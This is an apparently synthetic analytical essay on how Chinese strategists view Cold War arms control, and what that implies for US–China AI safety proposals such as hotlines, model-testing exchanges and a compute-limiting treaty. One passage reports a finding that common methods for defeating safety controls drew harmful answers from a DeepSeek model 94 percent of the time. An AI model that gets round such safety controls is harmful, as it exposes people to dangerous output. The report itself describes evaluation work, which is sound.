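# Chinese perspectives on Cold War arms control as a template for US–China AI relations

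## The US–Soviet model of arms control and its use in proposals for AI

Arms control is any restraint on weapons or their use that rivals agree to. Disarmament, the reduction or elimination of weapons, is only one possible aim. The best-known examples come from the Cold War. From 1963 on, Washington and Moscow installed crisis hotlines, negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons and worked out ways to check compliance. These practices form the US–Soviet model. Since 2023, several American writers have proposed applying all or part of it to competition with China over artificial intelligence.

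China took no part in the US–Soviet arms control agreements. According to Masters and Baumgartner's timeline for the Council on Foreign Relations, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, it stayed outside the 1963 test ban and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Its own policy rested on minimum deterrence, keeping only enough nuclear weapons to make retaliation credible, and on no first use, its pledge since 1964 never to use them first. Chinese writers long regarded the superpowers' agreements as a way for two stronger states to keep their lead.

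### Communication, limits and verification

US–Soviet arms control began with crisis communication. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments set up a direct line between their leaders, and in 1971 they added the Accidents Measures Agreement. According to a 1985 summary in the Christian Science Monitor, *Geneva Summit. Key nuclear arms control treaties signed by US and USSR*, the agreement required each side to tell the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized detonation and of unidentified objects on its early warning systems. Each side also had to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The Federation of American Scientists' catalogue *Arms Control Agreements* lists the hotline under "risk reduction", apart from the treaties on weapons, together with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which sets rules for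 warships and aircraft that meet at close quarters. Such steps are usually called confidence-building measures, a term that covers notifications, data exchange and hotlines that reduce misjudgment without limiting weapons.

The central text on limits is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It limited each side to 200 interceptors against long-range missiles, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. A companion agreement, SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years but did not limit bombers or warheads.

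The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with the 1972 agreements by national technical means, their own satellites and sensors, which could watch a rival without entering its territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drew on its text for the draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe thirteen years of inspections at former missile production sites, where monitors at the gates weighed, and sometimes x-rayed, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile.

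The main dates, most of them from Masters and Baumgartner, run as follows:

- **1963:** The hotline opens. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- **1968:** The same three states sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.
- **1971:** Accidents Measures Agreement.
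- **1972:** ABM Treaty and SALT I.
- **1979:** The two sides sign SALT II. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asks the Senate to set it aside.
- **1987:** The INF Treaty abolishes ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. It is the first agreement to cut nuclear arms; earlier ones had only set ceilings.
- **1991:** The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cuts long-range arsenals to no more than 6,000 warheads a side.
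- **2002:** The United States withdraws from the ABM Treaty.
- **2010:** New START sets a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the figure Collina gives in his summary of its terms.
- **2019:** The United States leaves the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it.
- **February 2026:** New START, the last bilateral treaty on nuclear arms, expires.

### Why limits suited two equal rivals

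The argument for two enemies promising not to defend themselves against each other's missiles starts from second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. When both sides have it, neither gains by striking first, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) cites a 1962 US intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

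Missile interceptors can upset this balance. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 700 of the victim's. The remaining 300 could still wreck the attacker's cities, so the attack would be pointless. But if the attacker also had 500 working interceptors, it might hope to stop all 300. Anticipating this, the other side would have a reason to build more missiles in peacetime and to fire early in a crisis, before it lost them. A cap of 200 interceptors, or more surely one of 100, would remove both reasons. The resulting situation, in which neither side has much incentive to strike first or to race in arms, is called strategic stability in the narrow sense. Some Chinese scholars use the phrase more broadly, for stable relations between states. The opposite aim is damage limitation, the effort to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear weapons so that its retaliation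 does less harm.

Soviet leaders did not accept this logic at first. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a May 2024 essay that draws on the historian Hal Brands, recounts that when the United States urged the Soviet Union to give up missile defenses in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral". Serious negotiations over arsenals began only when the Soviet Union had nearly reached parity with the United States.

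The timing of a freeze matters a good deal for China, because a freeze between a leader and a follower preserves the gap between them. The Soviet Union had already been offered such a deal in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Washington presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over all dangerous nuclear work. Moscow refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one team's conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The same team thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had grown vulnerable to each other.

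The hotline and the test ban are a partial exception, since both date from 1963, when the United States was still well ahead in nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison count the test ban among the shared interests the rivals found while each was still seeking superiority. Judging by these cases, communication and some narrow prohibitions can come before parity, though ceilings on the main arsenals took longer.

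### What American proposals ask of China

The model appeals to people in Washington partly because it never required friendship. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a 2026 newsletter essay, reports that hawkish analysts who worry about AI safety like to argue that the United States can reach arms agreements with a hostile China because it reached them with the Soviet Union. The essay expresses doubt that such narrow deals will be enough. Proposals for AI differ widely in how much of the model they adopt.

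Henry Kissinger, who took part in the 1972 negotiations as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They treat the nuclear record as guidance that needs adapting because AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, while AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe. AI also moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. Kissinger and Allison dismiss the most sweeping proposals of the time, including a six-month pause and a global governing body, as repeats of nuclear-era schemes that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty.

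The essay asks little of Beijing. Xi Jinping would meet Joe Biden privately, and each leader would explain how he judges the risks of AI, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it keeps its companies from exporting dangers. The two would then appoint an advisory group of scientists modeled on Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials hold talks that do not bind governments. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would come later, along with an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The essay proposes no limits on what China builds, but it casts China in the old Soviet role. It calls the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, and it ranks the US–Soviet effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as perhaps the most consequential result of arms control.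 China stayed outside the treaty at the center of that effort, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for more than two decades.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 2026), Knight and Singer cite a smaller Cold War precedent, in which American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent unauthorized nuclear use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) develops the same precedent and identifies the device as the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working without the right code. Such locks also protect a country when its rival uses them. RAND warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer must not also make it more advanced.

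Knight and Singer want the two countries to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities. These tests include red teams, groups that try to break a model's safety controls, and laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make hazardous substances. The countries would also discuss filters and usage restrictions that work from outside a model. The plan excludes anything that requires access to a model's inner workings, and it contains neither limits nor inspection. Knight and Singer ask China in particular to invest in technical capacity, so that an exchange is worth having, and to consider catastrophic risk as well as the political "content security" that Chinese regulators have traditionally put first. They already see progress, citing the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 tests of 18 language models in seven areas of severe risk. But they also cite US government research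 in which common methods for defeating safety controls drew harmful answers from a Chinese DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. Chinese readers will notice that this research came from a competitor's government.

Other recent American proposals are similarly limited. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing channel with a narrow scope and regular meetings. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers already discuss safety at sea, so their proposal has a precedent that Beijing signed.

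The draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, would go much further. They want to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would limit training, the computation that gives a model its abilities, by the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) it uses. China would have to ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what a Chinese company had already used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, after a review of the code and data.

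Kissinger and Allison had doubted that anyone could count AI like missiles. The draft treaty would count chips instead. Within 120 days China would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold follows from the treaty's training limits. According to the draft, 16 such chips need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller, undeclared cluster could hardly break the ban in a useful time. Monitoring at the declared sites would be continuous. China might also have to open suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's governing council agreed. American officials could interview Chinese researchers and station auditors in selected organizations, and Chinese whistleblowers would have a right to protection abroad.

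Several of the proposal's clauses come directly from the Cold War. Article X takes from the ABM Treaty the rule that each party uses its national technical means to check the others and does not interfere with theirs; the INF Treaty has similar wording. The proposal also cites the INF gate monitors as a precedent for monitoring chip factories and data centers. One of its precedents for the trade restrictions is CoCom, the Western committee that denied sensitive technology, including semiconductors, to the communist bloc. Beijing would view that precedent differently. The proposal calls the current US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, "especially relevant".

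In return, China would join the United States as one of the council's two initial members, each with a veto. The authors concede that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. Chip sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members. The treaty would also restrict research into better chip fabrication, so a country that entered with weaker chip factories would have trouble catching up without Washington's agreement. A state that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and other parties could use force, as a last resort, against any project they had credible reason to believe was aimed at superintelligence.

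The authors admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They propose gradual steps, starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of large training runs. These early steps are confidence-building measures, close to what Knight and Singer or Godek and Elmgren have in mind. Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) found little sign of any AI arms control agreement as of June 2026.

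Some of this thinking comes from outside the United States. Belfield (2024), writing from Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that states be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. He argues that computing hardware is easier to control than nuclear material, since each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The companies that dominate the most important steps, Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, are not Chinese, which is an obvious drawback for Beijing.

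The analogy also has critics in the West. Hatz collects the usual objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a warhead, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. She still defends the comparison, mostly for the vocabulary and cautionary examples it supplies. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues more bluntly against AI arms control with China, claiming that Beijing favors such agreements because it is behind and because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. The older Chinese complaint likewise treats the other side's interest in arms control as a move in the competition.

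### Who speaks for China

Chinese responses to these ideas come from people with very different levels of authority. A professor may be expressing only a personal opinion, even in words that would commit the state if a minister said them.

Government statements are the best evidence of what Beijing will accept, refuse or defend in public. They include leaders' speeches, State Council white papers, and remarks by Foreign Ministry officials and UN delegates. They are much weaker evidence of Beijing's motives, since diplomats choose their reasons for an audience, and a principle such as equality between states may have an unstated military calculation behind it.

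The texts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) show how the Chinese military teaches deterrence, secrecy and the likely conduct of an enemy. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, a title under which the army's Academy of Military Sciences and its National Defense University have both published volumes for educating officers. These books do not set policy, and a passage may reflect its drafters' argument for a larger role or budget. Editions can be several years apart, so an old passage may describe thinking that the army has since dropped.

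Chinese arms control scholars work at universities, state think tanks and institutes tied to the nuclear weapons program. Many have spent years in dialogues with Americans. They explain reasoning that officials leave out, and some of them advise the government. They also disagree with one another in print, so no single scholar can represent "the Chinese view". Selection bias is another problem, because scholars who write for foreign journals and attend joint meetings are more likely than most to think that talking is useful. A scholar's account deserves confidence when it matches both official statements and what China has built or signed. On its own, it shows that experts consider an idea respectable.

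AI scientists and policy advisers are the newest group. Several of those most visible abroad work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that in a crisis governments may be unable to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack, and she favors more expert dialogue. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has proposed that the official talks begin with misuse by nonstate actors and include confidence-building measures against cyber incidents. State media publish some views of this kind. In November 2025 China Daily ran an opinion piece that offered Cold War cooperation as a model for work on AI safety. Publication in a state-owned English-language newspaper shows that the authorities tolerate an argument and do not mind foreigners reading it, but it does not show that they have adopted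 it.

The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, showed how far removed these advisers are from the negotiations. Knight and Singer report that the United States sent technical experts from inside the government, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and American chip controls. Tsinghua's experts may well share American fears about runaway AI, but the officials who represented China in Geneva had other priorities.

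## Why China came to see arms control as a tool of the superpowers

China first set out its case against arms control in the summer of 1963. On July 25 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Six days later, Beijing called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and for a conference of heads of government to discuss it, according to the *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Peking Review (1963), an official English-language weekly, printed the letter proposing this to other governments. China had no bomb yet, and Taiwan held the Chinese seat at the United Nations, so Beijing could do little more than protest.

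China objected partly to the treaty's timing. The three signatories had already tested their weapons and could go on testing underground, but a country building its first bomb would find it much harder to start there. China's early tests all took place above ground. On October 16, 1964, the day of its first test, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". According to the text published by the USC US-China Institute, it said the three powers were trying to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly" and constrain every other country. In the Wilson Center's translation of the same statement, the government blamed this policy for the Chinese bomb, saying China would not have needed one if the powers had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons.

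Peking Radio had already accused Washington and Moscow of collusion, calling the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot" (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). The State Department dismissed the accusation as propaganda. But Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, counts keeping the bomb from China among the earliest objectives of US–Soviet arms control, and notes that the Kennedy administration considered preventive military action. She also writes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no interest in joining the United States against China. Beijing was right about an American motive, though it exaggerated the collusion.

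By 1966 China distrusted even its own proposals when the United States raised them. An American ambassador had asked whether Beijing would consider a mutual pledge of no first use, an idea China itself had put forward, in connection with the test ban. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, called this "a fraud" to lure China into the treaty. *Limited Test Ban*, a New Zealand Press Association report, said China would not join the ban under any circumstances or attend any disarmament conference.

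By 1968, China had nuclear weapons and could have signed that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of five recognized nuclear powers. Gallagher writes that it refused because the treaty's two-tiered structure privileged those powers and discriminated against other developing countries. Refusing also helped China politically, since it had broken with Moscow and was looking for partners in the Third World against both superpowers. Still, the principle had some influence on Chinese thinking. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, the arms control scholar Li Bin (2015) recalls that before the economic reforms of 1978, the Chinese felt embarrassed to criticize nuclear programs such as India's while China had one of its own.

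Li also says that Americans and Chinese use the term "arms race" differently, which helps explain why the superpowers' later treaties impressed Beijing so little. Americans usually mean a security dilemma, in which each side builds weapons because it fears the other. In China, the term always refers to a contest for global hegemony, or dominance over other states. In that sense of the term, a limit on American and Soviet missiles regulated the contest between the two superpowers but did nothing for the countries they hoped to dominate.

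### The offer of 1982

The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and could now put its own demands to the superpowers there. In his first speech its representative, Qiao Guanhua, described a pledge of no first use as "a strict test of their genuine desire for disarmament". A full proposal followed in June 1982, near the height of the arms race, when Foreign Minister Huang Hua addressed a special session on disarmament. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment book with Chinese contributors, sets out its terms:

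1. All nuclear states would agree not to use nuclear weapons. Until they did, each would promise never to use them against countries without such weapons, and never to use them first against the others.
2. The United States and the Soviet Union would permanently stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and each would cut its arsenal by half.
3. China would then do the same, and would negotiate with the other nuclear states on further reductions in "reasonable proportions".

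The second item gave the plan its Chinese nickname, "three stops and one reduction". It put the burden on the two countries with the most weapons. Even half of either arsenal would have been many times larger than China's, so the talks would still have begun between very unequal parties. Beijing also risked little by making the offer, because it had little reason to expect the superpowers to accept. Moscow did announce a no-first-use pledge that year, but according to Gallagher it did not change its operational plans and training to match, and Washington trusted the Soviet promise no more than the Chinese one.

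### Why China joined the treaties of the 1990s

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, and in 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which extends the 1963 ban on nuclear tests to underground explosions. The NPT still divided countries into nuclear and non-nuclear states, but China's situation had changed. Deng Xiaoping had concluded that a large war was unlikely for the next 20 years and had given priority to economic growth. In 1978 the military took 4.6 percent of gross national product, but by 1984 its share was down to 2.1 percent. Foreign trade made China more vulnerable to sanctions, and the United States would not fully carry out a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, which China's nuclear industry was eager for, until China joined the NPT.

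Gallagher doubts that these inducements alone would have been enough. By 1992 Washington and Moscow had declared that a nuclear war cannot be won, abolished their intermediate-range missiles and agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons. They had also promised to bring short-range nuclear weapons home, including American ones in South Korea. India's nuclear program had led Beijing to see proliferation more as a danger than as resistance by the weak. Egypt, Vietnam and other developing countries had also signed the treaty, which China had been refusing to sign partly for their sake.

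China still held part of its old objection when members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. It agreed to the extension with the reservation that this did not permit the nuclear powers to keep their weapons forever, as the Shanghai scholar Xia explains in *China's Nuclear Policy and International Order in the 21st Century*.

The CTBT was more demanding for China because it restricted China's own weapons. In 1992 the US Congress ordered a halt to American tests and called for a multilateral ban by 1996. China was then in the middle of a test series. It wanted smaller warheads for mobile missiles, which would be more likely to survive an attack than missiles in silos. By 1996 China had conducted 46 test explosions by Gallagher's count, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia. With so little data, Chinese designers would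 find it harder than Americans to trust an altered warhead they had not tested.

China nevertheless made several concessions in the last year of negotiations. It stopped insisting on a no-first-use agreement and on an exception for "peaceful" explosions, and it compromised on the rules for inspections. It kept testing until late July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. When it announced the halt, the government cited the wishes of many non-nuclear countries. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, it also said that China had by then built an effective force for self-defense.

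China's signature became important evidence in a dispute over whether Chinese thinking had changed or only Chinese tactics. During the talks, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston had proposed a way to tell. If Chinese officials had come to value cooperative security, they would accept a deadline that cut their nuclear tests short, but if they were only changing tactics, they would cooperate enough to look respectable and drag out the talks until the tests were finished. Based on the evidence available in the fall of 1995, Johnston wrongly predicted that China would not commit to a comprehensive ban in 1996 if that would hold back its weapons.

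Gallagher, who recounts this episode, argues that China's leaders signed because they believed the superpowers were coming round to Chinese ideas and had more or less met the terms of 1982, and because they had decided they could do without further tests. She does not conclude that China had learned to think like the United States. *China, Nuclear Weapons, and Arms Control* (2000), a Council on Foreign Relations study by the Americans Manning, Montaperto and Roberts, found several motives in different parts of the government, including prestige, good relations with Washington and the wish not to be isolated in the Security Council. The three could not agree that China had a single arms control strategy.

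The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang sees more continuity. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, summarizes his argument that China began to take part in multilateral arms control after Mao's death in 1976 but still regarded it as a device to trick or restrict China. That seems compatible with China's decision to sign the CTBT in 1996, when it made a sacrifice but remained suspicious. The treaty also preserved a large American lead in test data, so it is hard to argue that Beijing refuses every agreement that favors the stronger side. But the treaty applied the same ban to everyone and did not set different numerical limits for different countries.

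### Promises and rules before numbers

Gallagher also finds, more generally, that China and the United States look for different things in arms control. She draws on Chinese government statements, authoritative publications, the work of Chinese experts and the accounts of Americans who meet them regularly. She concludes that China has given more weight to declarations of intent, rules of behavior and self-restraint, while the United States has prioritized numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about military operations. Li describes the same preference from the Chinese side, saying that the best way to reduce the role of nuclear weapons is to constrain their use.

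Chinese diplomacy in the 1990s was consistent with this. In January 1994 Beijing sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft treaty on no first use. Russia agreed to a bilateral version that September, and the two countries also promised not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. When President Clinton visited Beijing in June 1998, the Chinese pressed him for a no-first-use agreement. He accepted only the promise about targeting, which Manning, Montaperto and Roberts call "largely political theater" because a missile can be retargeted in minutes.

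The two sides also disagreed about how trust develops. American officials expected it to come from success with specific, practical tasks. Chinese officials thought the two governments should first clarify their intentions and agree on general principles, which would make practical cooperation possible. The Americans had reason to be cautious about promises, since intentions can change much faster than arsenals. In 1993, for example, Russia withdrew the general no-first-use pledge that the Soviet Union had made in 1982.

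Promises also suit a country with few weapons, because they restrain the stronger side without limiting what the weaker one builds. China's preference for them therefore served its interests, just as the American preference for counting and inspecting served American ones. As evidence that China's preference was also sincere, Gallagher points out that Beijing kept commitments after they had become inconvenient. She reports that as of 2019 China had maintained its halt on nuclear testing, even though India and Pakistan had tested in 1998 and the US Senate had rejected the CTBT in 1999.

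### The charge of moving conditions

Critics in the United States see a simpler pattern, in which China raised its demands whenever the superpowers came close to meeting them. *China's Great Nuclear Wall*, a 2019 Washington Free Beacon essay, makes this case and relies on the American nuclear expert Brad Roberts for the 1995 demands. Roberts gives his own account in the study he wrote with Manning and Montaperto, which is the source for most of this table. START II was a follow-on treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in 1993.

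| Year | What China required before it would join | What Washington and Moscow had done |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | An end to testing, improving and making nuclear weapons; arsenals cut by half | Set ceilings, but no cuts |
| 1988 | "Drastic reductions" instead of the 50 percent figure | Signed the INF Treaty; begun negotiating START |
| 1995 | No first use; cuts far beyond START II; no tactical nuclear weapons; no research on missile defense; US nuclear weapons kept on American soil and off alert | Signed START and START II; promised to bring most tactical weapons home |
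| 1999 | Substantial cuts, to pave the way for the others | Left further reductions on hold |

The same three writers make the charge more sharply in *China: The Forgotten Nuclear Power*, a *Foreign Affairs* article (Roberts, Manning and Montaperto, 2000). The article says that once the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals by 60 percent, China switched to arguing that both countries should come down to its own level of roughly 400 warheads. Their longer study is more cautious. It quotes President Jiang Zemin in March 1999 asking for substantial cuts, with no mention of equal numbers, and attributes the idea of roughly comparable forces to "some Chinese arms controllers".

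The critics' accounts of the 1982 package also omit its first item, a demand for no first use. The United States never agreed to it, so one of the 1995 demands was already thirteen years old. The 1995 list did, however, add demands about missile defense, tactical weapons and American deployments abroad.

The Chinese reply is that American policy changed too, which reasonably explains some of the shifts. President Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in 1983, the year after Huang's speech, and missile defenses particularly worry a country with few missiles. But this does not explain the shift in 1988, when the superpowers had just signed their first treaty to reduce nuclear weapons, or the one in 1995, when the Clinton administration still supported the ABM Treaty. In 1988 Beijing replaced the percentage in its condition with an adjective, which made it impossible to say when the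 condition had been met.

China had much stronger reasons to distrust arms control from 1999 on. That May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and China reconsidered how large a deterrent it needed. In October the US Senate voted down the CTBT, which Xia says greatly damaged arms control in general. George W. Bush then withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty and sought new nuclear weapons that would be easier to use. Gallagher finds that China largely returned to its Cold War positions during his presidency. China had also learned that the Senate could block a treaty a president had signed, and that a new president could abandon one that had been in force for thirty years.

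China has sometimes relaxed its conditions. Manning, Montaperto and Roberts cite several cases in which Beijing dropped strict demands after winning some concession, and they suspect that its demands on nuclear talks might prove equally flexible. They also observe that Washington had offered China nothing in return for restraint, neither cuts in its own weapons nor limits on missile defense. The Free Beacon essay's claim that China "was simply not interested in nuclear arms control" is therefore hard to sustain for the 1990s, given the CTBT and the fact that nobody had tried a serious trade. The critics have a stronger case on numerical limits, since China has never accepted a negotiated ceiling on its arsenal and, as Haynes (2018) notes, its leaders have continued to say that the time for one has not yet come.

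### Arms control as a "struggle"

Relations improved under Barack Obama, but the older suspicion largely remained. In *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, Hiim and Trøan (2021) summarize their *Journal of Contemporary China* study of Chinese assessments over the previous decade. The study draws on sources including military texts, commentary in the army newspaper *PLA Daily*, and statements by officials. It finds that most Chinese strategists view arms control in terms of power politics, and that many see American invitations as a trap that would lock in US nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and let Washington claim the moral high ground.

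The 2013 edition of the army textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Chinese strategists nonetheless recognized that US–Russian agreements could benefit China by lowering the risk of nuclear war and holding down military spending. They worried that if the process succeeded, China would face more pressure to join and to reveal more about its forces. When Obama spoke of a world without nuclear weapons, Chinese observers called it "hollow talk" and pointed to his modernization of the American arsenal.

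Chinese opinion hardened under Donald Trump. Many analysts took his administration's call for three-way talks as an attempt to blame China for the expected end of New START. Beijing claimed that the United States was using complaints about Russian cheating as a pretext for leaving the INF Treaty, and really wanted to be free to deploy new missiles in Europe and Asia. In *PLA Daily*, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University called the withdrawal "entirely logical" for a country that keeps only the treaties that serve its interests. Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, reinforced this skepticism in 2020 when he boasted that the United States could "spend the adversary into oblivion".

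Writers for an army newspaper may have professional reasons to sound suspicious of American intentions. But hostility to Trump cannot explain the dismissive comments about Obama, which date from a time when relations were better and Washington was talking about disarmament. Hiim and Trøan found no sign that Joe Biden's arrival had softened opinion, although Chinese observers welcomed his extension of New START.

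They consider some of the Chinese skepticism excessive but not baseless, because American officials had made few specific proposals that would suit China. They think a deal covering only nuclear weapons is almost impossible, and that Washington would probably also have to discuss missile defense and its long-range conventional weapons. They also suggest that Beijing would find it harder to refuse talks among all five permanent members of the Security Council than an American invitation, because Chinese strategists have long worried about being isolated on disarmament.

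## How a small arsenal and no first use left little to negotiate

China stayed out of the superpowers' treaties partly because it distrusted both countries. Another reason was its own nuclear force, which Chinese leaders had built for a single purpose and kept small. The Chinese scholar Fan (2016), in *China's Nuclear Policy*, describes that purpose as stopping other countries from using nuclear weapons against China. In his account, the weapons were political and could not win a battle or an arms race. The agreements that suited Washington and Moscow therefore had little to offer China.

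### Paper tigers and nuclear blackmail

In 1946, Mao Zedong told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger", terrible to look at but unable to decide a war. In January 1955 he told the Finnish ambassador that the United States could not destroy a nation of 600 million people with its "small stack of atom bombs". *China's Nuclear Thinking* (Singh, 2026) cites an older explanation of the slogan, that it kept up Chinese morale until the country had a credible deterrent. The dates fit this explanation. William Alberque, a critic of Chinese policy who writes for the Pacific Forum, a research institute, notes that the leadership had secretly decided to build the bomb two weeks before Mao spoke to the ambassador.

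Mao recognized that the bomb was dangerous. President Truman had said during the Korean War that he was considering every weapon, and in March 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "as you use a bullet or anything else". Chinese leaders called this blackmail and believed only a country with its own bomb could resist it. On the day of China's first nuclear test, the government wrote of the nuclear powers in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty."

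To China's leaders, a few nuclear weapons seemed enough to end the blackmail. Mao said in the mid-1960s that with six atomic bombs, for example, China could be sure nobody would dare to bomb its cities. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and he later made "few but good" the rule for building it. Fan adds that China never sized its force by calculating how much damage an enemy would find unacceptable, as American planners did in the 1960s. Mao thought it hardly mattered who had more weapons, so a treaty to balance arsenals addressed a problem he did not think China had.

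### Restraint instead of a ceiling

No first use follows from the same reasoning. If nuclear weapons serve only to prevent nuclear attack, China has no need to fire first, and its 1964 pledge rules that out "at any time and under any circumstances". The pledge also affects how many weapons China needs. A country that plans to strike first needs many accurate warheads on high alert to destroy the enemy's missiles, while one that plans only to retaliate needs enough warheads to survive an attack and destroy some cities.

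Chinese officials present this restraint as their country's contribution to arms control. The State Council Information Office says in its 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, that China's "greatest contribution" is having "the most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy among all nuclear-weapon states". It adds that China has carried out the fewest nuclear tests of those states and has closed weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai. In this view, a treaty would commit China to restraint it already practices voluntarily.

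The difficulty for Washington is that China can end its self-restraint without telling anyone. China has published no numerical limit and has no obligation to give notice before it changes course. By contrast, a party to the ABM Treaty had to give six months' notice before leaving, and the other side knew exactly which limits would lapse.

Beijing has offered to negotiate the no-first-use pledge itself. In July 2024 it again proposed a treaty on mutual no first use, this time circulating a draft text to all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies, or IISS (2024), compared this with the American and Russian proposals of the time and judged each country's position unacceptable to at least one of the other two.

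Numerical limits were no easier to agree on, because China had so little to trade. By Zhang's account, China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. A year later Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, put the American arsenal at about 20 times the size of China's, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. At that ratio, if both countries cut their arsenals by half, the United States would give up ten times China's original total and still have 20 times as many warheads as China. A freeze would also preserve the ratio. A common ceiling of 1,550, the New START figure, would have allowed China to increase its arsenal fivefold. A common ceiling at China's level would require the United States and Russia to scrap at least 90 percent of all their warheads, according to a calculation in Russia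 in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal.

### Warheads in storage

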